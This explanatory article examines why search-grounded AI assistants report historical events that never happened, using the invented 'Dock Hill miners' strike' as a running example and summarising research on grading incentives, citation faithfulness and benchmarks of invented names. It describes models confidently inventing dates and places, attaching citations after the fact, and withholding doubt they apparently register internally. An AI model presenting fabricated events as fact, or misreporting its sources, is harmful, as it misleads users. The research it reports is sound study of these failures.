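# Fabricated historical events in search-grounded AI assistants and why grounding fails

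## How a search-grounded assistant answers, and what counts as a fabricated event

A search-grounded assistant is a language model that retrieves documents, from the web or a private store, and should base its answer on them. Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. ChatGPT works this way when it searches the web, and so do Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and Claude when a developer gives it a search tool. Companies added search to supply recent information, reduce errors and let readers check statements against sources.

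Even with search, these assistants sometimes report events that never happened, giving a date or place and often a link. A "fabricated event" here is one that an assistant presents as real but that never happened. The term does not imply an intent to deceive.

One example of a question about a fabricated event is "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike end?" As far as anyone can tell, there was no such strike. A program made up the name for Jung and Gonen's *PHANTOMBENCH* (2026), a test set of plausible names for things that do not exist. The program joins a pattern common in real names (here, it seems, "miners' strike") to a rarer phrase ("Dock Hill") and discards the result if it appears in a very large collection of text. Jung and Gonen concede that this check could miss something real but unrecorded, so a strike at some Dock Hill cannot be ruled out entirely.

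A question has a false premise when it assumes something untrue. For example, "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike end?" assumes that a fabricated strike took place, while "Did the Dock Hill miners' strike take place?" leaves that open.

### From question to cited answer

A search-grounded assistant first chooses whether to search or answer directly. According to Google's developer documentation, the Gemini model analyses the prompt and determines whether a search could improve the answer. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* states that a search may start automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation page gives more specific criteria, under which Claude searches for information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly from stable knowledge such as "established facts".

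A fabricated strike said to have ended decades ago looks much like an established fact. It is also absent from the training data, but the model would have to detect that gap for it to prompt a search. If the model doesn't search, it answers from parametric memory, meaning whatever it can produce from training alone. Researchers call this closed-book answering. The chat window may look the same to the user, and the missing links may be the only sign that the assistant looked nothing up.

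If the model searches, it first writes the queries. OpenAI describes a researcher asking for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the first results, try something narrower. Google's guide for website owners describes "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries at once. For Dock Hill, a rewritten query such as "Dock Hill miners' strike end date" would repeat the false premise, and a broader one such as "miners' strike end date" would return real strikes. A query about whether the strike happened would be more useful. None of the sample queries published by the three companies checks whether an event happened, but none of their sample questions contains a false premise either.

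The next step is ranking. Google's AI features use its ordinary ranking systems to pick web pages, and those systems can only rank pages that exist. In one web search on the Dock Hill question, the top result was *Chapter 14* (2009), a text on libcom.org about July and August 1984. That July, the leaders of the TGWU, a British transport union, called a national dock strike while the miners were also on strike. The page matches the words "dock", "miners" and "strike" but has nothing to do with any Dock Hill.

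Research systems often give the model a fixed number of search results, whether or not any of them contains the answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), for example, splits documents into passages of roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the model the five that score highest on BM25, a formula based on the words a passage shares with the query.

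When no retrieved page describes the event, the result is a retrieval miss. A miss means the search failed if the strike is real but obscure, but it is the only correct result for the Dock Hill strike, which never happened. The model receives much the same material in both cases, because people rarely publish pages saying that a strike did not take place.

Systems usually trim the retrieved text before adding it to the model's context, the block of instructions, question and passages from which the model generates its answer. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude writes and runs code to filter the search results. Trimming saves space and removes irrelevant text, but it can also remove the words that show which strike a date refers to.

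*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how often this stage goes wrong. It examines three open-source "deep research" systems, which run many searches and pass notes between several models before writing a long report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets copied out of single pages failed a check that the page supported the whole snippet. When the same system summarised all the pages returned for a query together, 62% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake. Part of that gap comes from how the mistakes were counted, because a copied snippet has fewer ways to fail than a paraphrase, and the larger figure includes lost citations as well as unsupported content. But MS-Agent, another of the three, summarised one page at a time and made mistakes in only 0.9% of sentences. Combining pages seems to be the hard part, and it is also where the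 details of two strikes could most easily get mixed up.

Once the context is in place, the model generates the answer one token at a time. An answer is grounded if it is based on the retrieved documents. Developers usually ask for grounding with an instruction such as "use only the passages below". This instruction is just more text in the context, so it makes some continuations more likely than others but does not switch off parametric memory.

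The right response to the Dock Hill question is to abstain, which means declining to answer, saying that the answer is unknown, or challenging the question. Jung and Gonen sort abstentions into five kinds. In one of them, the model withholds the detail but accepts that the thing exists. An answer of this kind, such as "The exact end date of the Dock Hill strike is not recorded", would still leave the reader believing in the strike. A better answer treats the name as a possible mistake and asks whether the user means the British miners' strike of 1984–85. Jung and Gonen also noticed that web search often helps commercial assistants abstain on invented names, probably because the search finds no match, so assistants may often abstain on the Dock Hill question too.

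The last step attaches citations. Google's system returns a web address and the start and end positions of the part of the answer that the page should support. Anthropic's also returns a quotation from the page, but the quotation does not always support the whole statement. In an example from Anthropic's own documentation, the answer gives the date and town of the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth, with one citation for the whole statement, and the quoted text contains the date but not the town. The full page may well contain both, but a reader could not tell from the quotation alone.

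Some systems have the model write citations as part of the answer, while others finish the text and then look for pages to go with it. An earlier version of Google's *AI features and your website* described the company's models as finding more supporting pages while the response was being generated. A page linked this way is not necessarily a source of the answer.

### True, supported and faithful

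A cited answer can be good in three ways that are easy to confuse. It is true if it matches the facts. It is supported if the cited source states or clearly implies it. Its citation is faithful if the model used that source to reach the answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether a cited document supports an answer from whether the model used that document to produce it. In its example, the question "What is the capital of Germany?" is answered with "Berlin" and a link to a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from parametric memory and then attached a document that supports it. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. The printed answer is identical in both cases.

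Their formal definition of faithfulness requires that the document be among those retrieved, that it support the statement, and that the statement causally depend on it. Separating use from support is more convenient for classifying errors, because a model can use a page and still misreport it.

Khan and Bhuyan report a case in which an answer is true but the cited passage does not support it. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article on Ledger. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of another passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, which never mentions the film, even though the Ledger passage was still available. Because the test deliberately manipulated a passage,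 it shows that citations can follow surface wording, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

Conversely, an answer can be false even when its source supports it. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact and cited the story. The story supported the false claim, and the answer very probably came from it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) uses the incident as an opening example.

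A citation can also be faithful when the answer is neither true nor supported. Suppose an assistant reads a page on the 1984–85 strike, which ended on 3 March 1985, and answers that the Dock Hill strike ended on that day, with a link to the page. The date came from the page, but the page contains nothing about Dock Hill.

Because a fabricated event is false by definition, the other two properties mainly affect how someone could catch the error and fix it. A reader who opens the link has a fair chance of noticing the error if the source does not support the claim. If the source does support it, the link reinforces the error, and only a second, independent source will help. Faithfulness matters more to developers, because cleaning up the document store will not remove the cause of the error if the event came from parametric memory and the link was added afterwards.

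### Four routes to an event that never happened

In the Dock Hill case, the user supplies the event and the assistant elaborates on it. The invented name passes from the prompt into the search queries, and each later step can add detail, such as an end date, a union, or perhaps a settlement. The user's mistake may be innocent, such as a half-remembered name or something from a novel. The assistant could have stopped this at several points, most obviously by checking the premise before answering.

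Sometimes an assistant fabricates an event the user didn't ask about. A user requests a short history of a mining town, and the answer mentions a strike in 1911 that no source records. The prompt contains no suspicious name for a developer to test for, and the false sentence appears among true ones. The closest measurement comes from models without search. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers in which models had correctly abstained on an invented name, and 11 of those still contained false information about something related. An assistant could therefore reject the Dock Hill strike and then describe another invented strike nearby.

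A retrieved page can also contain the false event, which the assistant then repeats. This happened with the bees, although they were an imaginary technology and not a dated event. A spoof article about a strike would be repeated in the same way. In such cases, search, context and citation may all have worked as designed, and the model followed its grounding instruction. The fault lies in which pages the system treats as reliable, or in how well the model recognises satire, fiction and error. OpenAI warns users on its help page that search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect".

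The remaining route is to merge or redate real events. The Dock Hill strike that "ended on 3 March 1985" is a merger, since it takes its name from the question and its date from a different strike. An assistant could also combine the dock strike and the miners' strike of 1984 into one dispute, or move a real walkout to another year. Because every part has a source, the result can look well supported to anyone who checks the parts separately. An account that gets a date wrong by one day is an ordinary error about a real event, whereas an account that places a strike in a year when nobody struck describes something that did not occur. Cases in between will depend on judgement.

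The routes can overlap. In the Dock Hill answer with the borrowed date, the user named the event and the assistant filled it in from a real one. It still matters which route an experiment tests, because a study that plants false documents is relevant to repeated errors but has little to do with events that the model adds by itself.

### What "hallucination" means

Most research on these failures uses the term "hallucination", but not always with the same meaning. Shao uses it for plausible output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information, so the bees count. Hirsch and colleagues use it for a statement that the model's inputs do not fully support. By that definition the bees would not count, because the input contained them, but a true sentence from parametric memory would count. Jung and Gonen count any response to an invented name as a hallucination unless the model abstains.

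Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) argue in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* that the literature uses "hallucination" loosely, and they divide it into narrower terms. All three work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells a RAG product. A "factual hallucination" is a wrong answer. A "grounding violation" is an answer that the document store doesn't support, whether or not it is correct. The usual mechanism is "parametric leakage", in which the model answers from its training instead of from the documents. They argue that leakage deserves attention even when the answer is right, because the same behaviour produces a confident fabrication when parametric memory lacks the right answer, as it always does for an event that never happened.

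"Hallucination" here means a false statement presented as fact, whatever its origin. The term covers a spoof story repeated accurately from a web page, but not a true answer with the wrong link. The definition matters when reading percentages. A hallucination rate as Hirsch and colleagues define it can rise because a model added correct background knowledge, and it can stay at zero while the model repeats every falsehood in its sources.

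## Theory: why guessing pays and why an empty search proves little

An assistant that finds nothing about the Dock Hill strike could say so, but language models often answer anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They argue that learning from text leaves a model with gaps, which it fills by guessing, and that the usual tests reward the guesses. They discuss search only briefly, and most of their examples are questions that have an answer, so applying the argument to an event that never happened takes some extra work.

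### Dates have no pattern to learn

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

A model can learn to spell because the same patterns recur across millions of documents. Birthdays have no such pattern and the end dates of strikes have very little, so knowing when a hundred strikes ended helps little in working out when another did. Kalai and colleagues call these "arbitrary facts". If the training text didn't contain the date, the model can only guess.

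Nobody can list the facts missing from a training set, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how common they are from the items that appear exactly once in a sample. If there are many of those, the sample probably missed many others. For example, if one in five strike reports in the training text is the only report of its strike, then roughly one in five future questions drawn from the same mix will be about a strike the text never mentioned. The model may well have memorised the strikes it saw once, which are used here only to estimate what the text left out.

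Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. In their setting, a model learns from N examples, each of which pairs a question with its one right answer or with "I don't know". Let s be the share of examples whose question gets an answer only once in the whole set, and let m be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for a birthday). Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

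error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s = 20%, N = 100 million examples and, for now, δ = 0, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts 90 points, and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some learning method gets the error rate down to about s, so no one could raise the bound much when N is large.

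The last term, δ, is the reason the model doesn't output "I don't know" every time. It measures a kind of miscalibration. For all the responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total share of the training text. A model that always abstains makes no errors, but its δ is large because the training text is full of answers. Next-word training pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

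So the bound constrains a model that has just finished pretraining, the stage at which it learns to imitate text. Companies then train their assistants further, which can raise δ. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The 18% is therefore not a minimum for ChatGPT or any other product. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

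Behind this bound is a more general theorem that links producing false statements to failing to recognise them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods, and label as true every statement to which the model gives more than a threshold probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's rate of false output is at least twice its rate of wrong labels. There are two ways for a label to be wrong:

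- If a falsehood is above the threshold, the model gives it a fair amount of probability and will sometimes produce it.
- If a truth is below the threshold, a calibrated model must still put about as much total probability down there as the training text does. Falsehoods vastly outnumber truths in that region, so most of the probability goes to them.

Vempala, a co-author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, puts it roughly this way in a talk of the same title: "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate".

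In the arbitrary-facts setting, every question has a right answer, so the setting doesn't cover the Dock Hill question. Extending it to that question seems fairly safe, though, because a model whose training data includes nothing about Dock Hill or some real but obscure strike has little basis for telling the two apart. If it gives dates for the real strike, it will probably give one for Dock Hill.

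In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede that the theory doesn't explain invented book and article references. Publications tend to be mentioned many times, on personal pages, CVs and reference lists, so few should appear only once, yet models have often made up references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. A shortage of text is also unlikely to be the cause when an assistant invents a detail about a famous event, such as the British miners' strike of 1984–85.

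### What a right-or-wrong test rewards

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain, and Vempala sees no reason in principle why it couldn't bring the error rate down to zero. Kalai and colleagues say it hasn't because of how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday, with p around 1/365, scores higher on average than abstaining.

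"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, the grading instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

Accuracy scores can hide how often a model answers wrongly. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues report results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one agreed answer each. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it made more than three times as many errors.

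The obvious fix is to charge for errors. Give one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and minus k for a wrong answer, so that

score = P(correct) − k × P(wrong).

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores zero, the expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model is right. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). This threshold is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.8 for k = 4 and 0.9 for k = 9. With no penalty it is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right is better than abstaining. Do Rosario and colleagues used k = 4 to score commercial RAG products. Kalai and colleagues instead choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which gives 4 for t = 0.8.

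Even a small penalty reverses the order of the two OpenAI models, with GPT-5-mini scoring higher than o4-mini once k exceeds about 0.08. At k = 4 both score below zero, GPT-5-mini at −0.67 and o4-mini at −2.87, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score higher than either.

It is harder to show that the scoring has shaped the models. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI report results on many of these benchmarks when they release models. In February 2026 they also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy. Grok 4 dropped from 49% to 36% correct, while its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.02 to 0.21. A company that cared only about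 accuracy would have rejected the version that abstained. These findings are good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence that companies have followed it.

### What search changes

Search weakens the statistical argument, because the bound depends on what the training text contained, and a search can retrieve a newspaper report that the training text lacked. The argument still applies to events that neither the training text nor the search results cover. The number of such events depends on the search system, so the formula above can't give it.

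Kalai and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that the scoring argument holds for any language model, including one with retrieval, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search doesn't produce a confident answer. In 2026 they add that better search won't bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, have no available answer.

How good a guess is after a failed search depends on what the failure indicates about whether the event happened. As an illustration, with all numbers assumed, suppose users ask an assistant for the dates of 1,000 events, of which 900 are real and 100 never happened. Search finds a page for 70% of the real events. For 40% of the unreal ones, it returns a misleading near match, a page about something else that seems to describe the event. In all other cases the search is "empty", meaning it returns nothing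 that seems to fit.

The search is then empty for 270 real events and 60 that never happened, so 82% of the 330 events with empty searches are real. Suppose also that the model can recall the date of a real event half the time, but can't tell a true memory from a guess. If it answers anyway, it will be right in 135 of the 330 cases, or 41%. The table compares this with a search that finds 98% of real events.

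| After an empty search | Search finds 70% of real events | Search finds 98% of real events |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 270 | 18 |
| Unreal events | 60 | 60 |
| Chance that the event is real | 82% | 23% |
| Chance that a guessed date is right | 41% | 12% |
| Average score for guessing, k = 0 | +0.41 | +0.12 |
| Average score for guessing, k = 4 | −1.95 | −3.42 |

The first search proves little because an empty result only halves the odds that the event is real. Those odds start at 9 to 1. An empty result is twice as likely for an unreal event (60%) as for a real one (30%), so it lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1. With the better search, an empty result is thirty times as likely for an unreal event, so the odds fall to 0.3 to 1. The strength of an empty search as evidence therefore depends mostly on how often the system misses real events, and an assistant may have no good estimate of that.

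Denying the event isn't safe either. "There was no such strike" would be right only 18% of the time after the 70% search and 77% of the time after the 98% search, both below the 80% that k = 4 requires. In both cases the defensible answer is to say that the search found nothing and ask where the user came across the name.

Some of the assumptions are probably too favorable to guessing. If search can't find an event, it's likely that few people wrote about it, so the model is less likely to remember it. If the model recalled only one in ten of the events that search missed, a guess would be right about 8% of the time. Guessing would still be the better choice under k = 0.

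Other assumptions could change the result in either direction. If only half of the events in users' questions were real, an empty 70% search would leave a 33% chance that the event happened. A model that could identify which dates it had recalled correctly would do much better than the table suggests, because it could answer in those 135 cases and abstain in the other 195.

The usual tests seem most misleading about the first number in the example, the starting chance that the event is real. Every question in SimpleQA has an agreed answer, so in effect all of its events are real. If the starting chance is 100%, an empty search leaves it at 100%, however good the search is. Tuning an assistant on such questions would give it no reason to treat an empty search as a sign that the event never happened. This is an inference from how the test works, and it would take an experiment to show that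 real assistants have learned to disregard empty searches.

Searches that return results cause a separate problem. In the example, 670 searches return a page that seems to fit, but in 40 of them the event never happened and the page is only a near match. An assistant that trusts whatever it finds will be right about the event's existence 94% of the time. In the other 6%, it may well give a false date with a link attached. Neither an abstention rule for empty searches nor more caution about parametric memory would prevent this.

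### Objections, and whether new grading would be enough

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that missing knowledge can't be the whole cause of hallucination. They gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist it described. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, all without search, the share of wrong choices ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of these errors despite answering the separate questions correctly.

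Hu and colleagues think that a common association can override the fact that should decide a question. In one of their examples, a model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein fits the description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. It may still pick Einstein because his name appears so often with relativity. Similarly, the words "miners' strike" in a question about Dock Hill might lead a model to 1984–85 regardless of the place name. Search wouldn't necessarily help, because it adds retrieved pages to the prompt, and in these tests the prompt already contained the deciding fact.

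The experiment is more persuasive than the accompanying theory. The main theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates, and it follows almost directly that the more common one wins. The disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is also milder than it may look, since their 2025 paper also lists poorly fitting models, unusual questions and errors in the training text as causes of false output.

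Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. They doubt that extra hallucination tests would achieve much while popular rankings keep rewarding guesses. Their February 2026 experiment suggests that stating a penalty isn't enough for the four models they tested. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues treat this as overconfidence that the new scoring reveals, and developers would still have to train it away.

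The scoring also recognises only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, a simplification that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. This matters particularly for invented events. A reply that accepts that the Dock Hill strike happened but declines to give its end date would probably count as an abstention, and so score the same as one that questions whether the strike happened.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raises a different, commercial objection in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations, but expects users to dislike the result. *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* summarises the argument that many people might leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. Xing adds that estimating a model's certainty takes more computing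 than guessing, and concludes that hallucinations will persist until the business incentives change.

The 2026 paper contains part of an answer. A model that responds to stated stakes can guess when a user wants a guess and hold back when an error would be serious. GPT-5-mini comes close to guessing on request. When told to make its best guess, it left 1.5% of SimpleQA questions unanswered, down from 63.2%. But Kalai and colleagues admit that people rarely say how confident they want an assistant to be, so a company would still have to choose a default.

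Xing's 30% is a guess about users, but it happens to be close to the rate in the illustration above. An assistant that abstained after every empty search would leave 330 of the 1,000 questions unanswered, and 270 of those would be about events that really happened. With the search that finds 98% of real events, it would leave only 78 unanswered, including 18 about real events. A company with a good search system therefore has less to lose if its assistant abstains.

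## Experiments without search: how models respond to events that never happened

The theory predicts that a model that gives dates for real but obscure strikes will probably give one for the invented Dock Hill strike too. The simplest test is to ask the model about invented events without search or documents, so that its answer comes entirely from parametric memory. A search-grounded assistant is in the same position when it answers without searching, and in nearly the same position when its search finds nothing.

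### Asking about 62,411 things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen asked 21 models questions of this kind. PHANTOMBENCH contains 62,411 invented names, of which 36,901 are medical, scientific and legal terms. Nearly all the others are names of events, mostly gatherings such as conferences, festivals and competitions. About 7,600 are the kind of event a history book or newspaper archive would cover: 3,567 elections, 1,854 "social issues" (including the Dock Hill strike), 1,168 "historical events", 680 accidents and 300 natural disasters.

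The program made up events using patterns and phrases from about 300,000 real ones in Wikidata, a public database. Some results, such as "Delta Air train crash", could pass for real in conversation, though "Hama Battle of Fort" hardly could.

To exclude the names of real events, Jung and Gonen checked each name, in four styles of capitalisation, for exact matches in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books and academic papers. The search would miss a real accident involving Delta and an airport train if nothing in Dolma contained the exact phrase "Delta Air train crash". It would also miss any event first reported after 2023, when the collection ends.

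The models then received four kinds of questions about each name: whether the event was real, what it was about, when it happened and where it happened. The last three falsely assume that the event took place. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as an abstention or a hallucination. On a sample of 120 replies, its labels agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels agreed with one another.

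Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) answered questions about every name. On average, they treated the named thing as real in 16.2% of replies to the direct question and 33.4% of replies about its meaning. The table gives averages for the categories closest to history, calculated from Jung and Gonen's results for each model. The top row weights every category equally, so 300 natural disasters count as much as 28,347 medical terms from one source.

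| Hallucination rate, average of six models | Is it real? | What was it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 categories | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |
| Historical events | 16.8% | 33.1% | 28.0% | 34.3% |
| Natural disasters | 20.3% | 32.6% | 24.7% | 30.2% |
| Accidents | 19.0% | 32.2% | 24.1% | 29.0% |
| Social issues, including strikes | 19.9% | 34.0% | 19.5% | 27.5% |
| Elections | 9.1% | 24.6% | 14.2% | 21.6% |

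The models gave more false dates and places for invented historical events than for any other category in the table. In five of the six models, the date question produced more hallucinations than the direct question, so these models must have given dates for some events that they did not accept as real when asked directly. The averages imply that this happened for at least 11% of the names. A model's parametric memory can contain enough to cast doubt on an event, but the model may not express that doubt unless the user asks for it.

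The models differed widely, though. Llama 3.1 8B answered 4.6% of the date questions about invented historical events, while Gemma 3 12B answered 81.1%. Without Gemma 3, the 28% average in the table falls to 17%. Across all categories and questions, the six models' answer rates ranged from 7.3% to 73.3%, with the same two models at the extremes.

Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models had the lowest rates, but they also abstained relatively often on well-known real names. Some of their success on invented events seems to come from a general reluctance to answer rather than good judgement.

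When a model does answer, it can give many details. Asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B named North Tarrytown, New York, and also called the accident the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Mistral 7B's answer began more cautiously, with a remark that the crash was not widely known. It then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles International Airport on 1 November 2017, a date so precise that a reader would have little reason to suspect it.

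### Larger models and models that reason first

Jung and Gonen tested larger models on a subset of 1,200 names. Of these, 100 were historical events, and most of the rest were other kinds of events. Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model hallucinated on 16.0% of the date questions, compared with 1.3% for the 8-billion one. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate fell from 32.1% in the smallest model to 10.0% in the 14-billion one, then rose to 33.4% in the 32-billion one.

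Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated on 33.3% of the date questions in this subset and accepted 29.3% of the names when asked directly whether they were real. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 37.2% and 22.3%. Flash also judged the responses, including its own.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, showed the widest gap between question types. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted only 4.7% of the names when asked directly, but at its low reasoning setting it hallucinated on 56.2% of date questions and 80.4% of place questions. At the medium setting, the date figure fell to 38.0%, but the model finished only 48% of its replies to date questions before reaching the length limit, and Jung and Gonen counted only finished replies. The extra reasoning may have helped, or the model may have reached the limit on the questions that would have produced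 false dates.

The results for real names support generalizing from obscure events to invented ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented names with how often they abstained on rare names (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question and data set, the correlation was 0.755 between invented and rare names, but only 0.322 between invented and common names. A model that tends to answer questions about rare things also tends to answer questions about things that don't exist, much as the theory suggests, though the correlation doesn't show that the two rates are equal.

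It is unclear whether these names make the test too easy or too hard. Two human raters found the invented entities less specific than rare real ones, averaging 2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale. A garbled name may prompt a model to abstain where a convincing one would not, but a vague name may match something real that the corpus search missed. The tested models are also dated. The newest Google generation among them was Gemini 2.5, and Google has since released Gemini 4.

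### Can a model register a false event without saying so?

The gap between direct and indirect questions suggests that a model can contain information that an event never happened, even when its answer leaves this out. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, looked for such information in the probabilities a model assigns to text. They trained a small model (318 million parameters) only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China from antiquity to the early twentieth century.

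Their measure was perplexity, which is low when the model predicts a text well. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(token given the tokens before it)).

A perplexity of 31 means that the text was about as hard to predict as a choice among 31 equally likely tokens at every step.

Chen and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompts, 92 of each. The first kind described real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching from Longxi. The second described events that never happened, such as Emperor Taizong ordering the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. The third added an invented action to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination of 1057 and presenting the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the fabricated ones and 132.8 for the mixtures.

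The difference in average perplexity is very unlikely to be due to chance, but perplexity wouldn't reliably identify fabricated events. The scores vary so much within each group that, on a rough normal approximation, a randomly chosen fabricated event would have a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen real one only about 77% of the time. One of the printed fabricated examples, in which a star falls on the Song capital and turns into a giant, has a perplexity of 21.7, lower than the 27.1 for Li Jing's real campaign against the Turks.

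It is also not entirely clear what the signal measures. Chen and colleagues argue that the model has learned which people go with which events, since the complete real prompts appear at most once in the training text. But parts of those prompts appear more often. The phrase about Huo Qubing leaving Longxi occurs 40 times, while the phrase about conquering the Arabs never occurs. Familiar wording could therefore explain much of the difference. Flying machines are also odd enough in a chronicle to raise perplexity by themselves, whereas an invented strike with an ordinary name might barely raise it.

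Whatever the signal is, it didn't lead the model to express doubt. One prompt stated that the admiral Zheng He had brought the art of flight back from the far west. In the model's continuation, the emperor has the device tested in the palace gardens, rewards Zheng He with a thousand taels of silver and orders ten flying boats for coastal patrols. Phrases such as "I do not know" appeared less often in continuations for unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than for familiar ones (8.3%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in classical writing, where ministers often claim ignorance before giving a detailed answer. They call the difference suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

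Chen and colleagues repeated the perplexity test on four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones. The test separated real from fabricated history in all but the two smallest Japanese models. None of the eight models expressed significantly more uncertainty about unfamiliar questions. For the English and Japanese models, however, the researchers measured this with a separate set of questions, so it isn't a direct test on the invented events.

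They conclude that models need explicit training to say "I don't know". The experiment is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't quite prove it, because all eight models are small and trained only to continue text, and in a chronicle the sentence after a claim rarely denies it. The result does show that a signal in a model's probabilities need not affect its wording, so an assistant needs something that connects the two.

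### The signal that turns off "I don't know"

Two interpretability studies, which look inside models for the causes of their behaviour, suggest what that connection might be. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the rest.

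At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, x. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite x as a sum of a few "directions" picked from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

where each d is a direction, each a measures how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. Most of the a's are zero for any given token, which makes it easier to work out what the active ones stand for. To find directions that track recognition, Ferrando and colleagues took the share of known entities on which each direction was active and subtracted the share of unknown entities. Some directions were active almost only on one group, and the best ones worked for all four types of entity.

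One direction in Gemma 2 2B responded to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", the latter presented as a Beatles song, but not to *12 Angry Men* or "Yellow Submarine". The direction therefore doesn't simply respond to unusual words. A name like "Dock Hill miners' strike", which combines common words in an unfamiliar way, might activate something similar, but neither study tested events.

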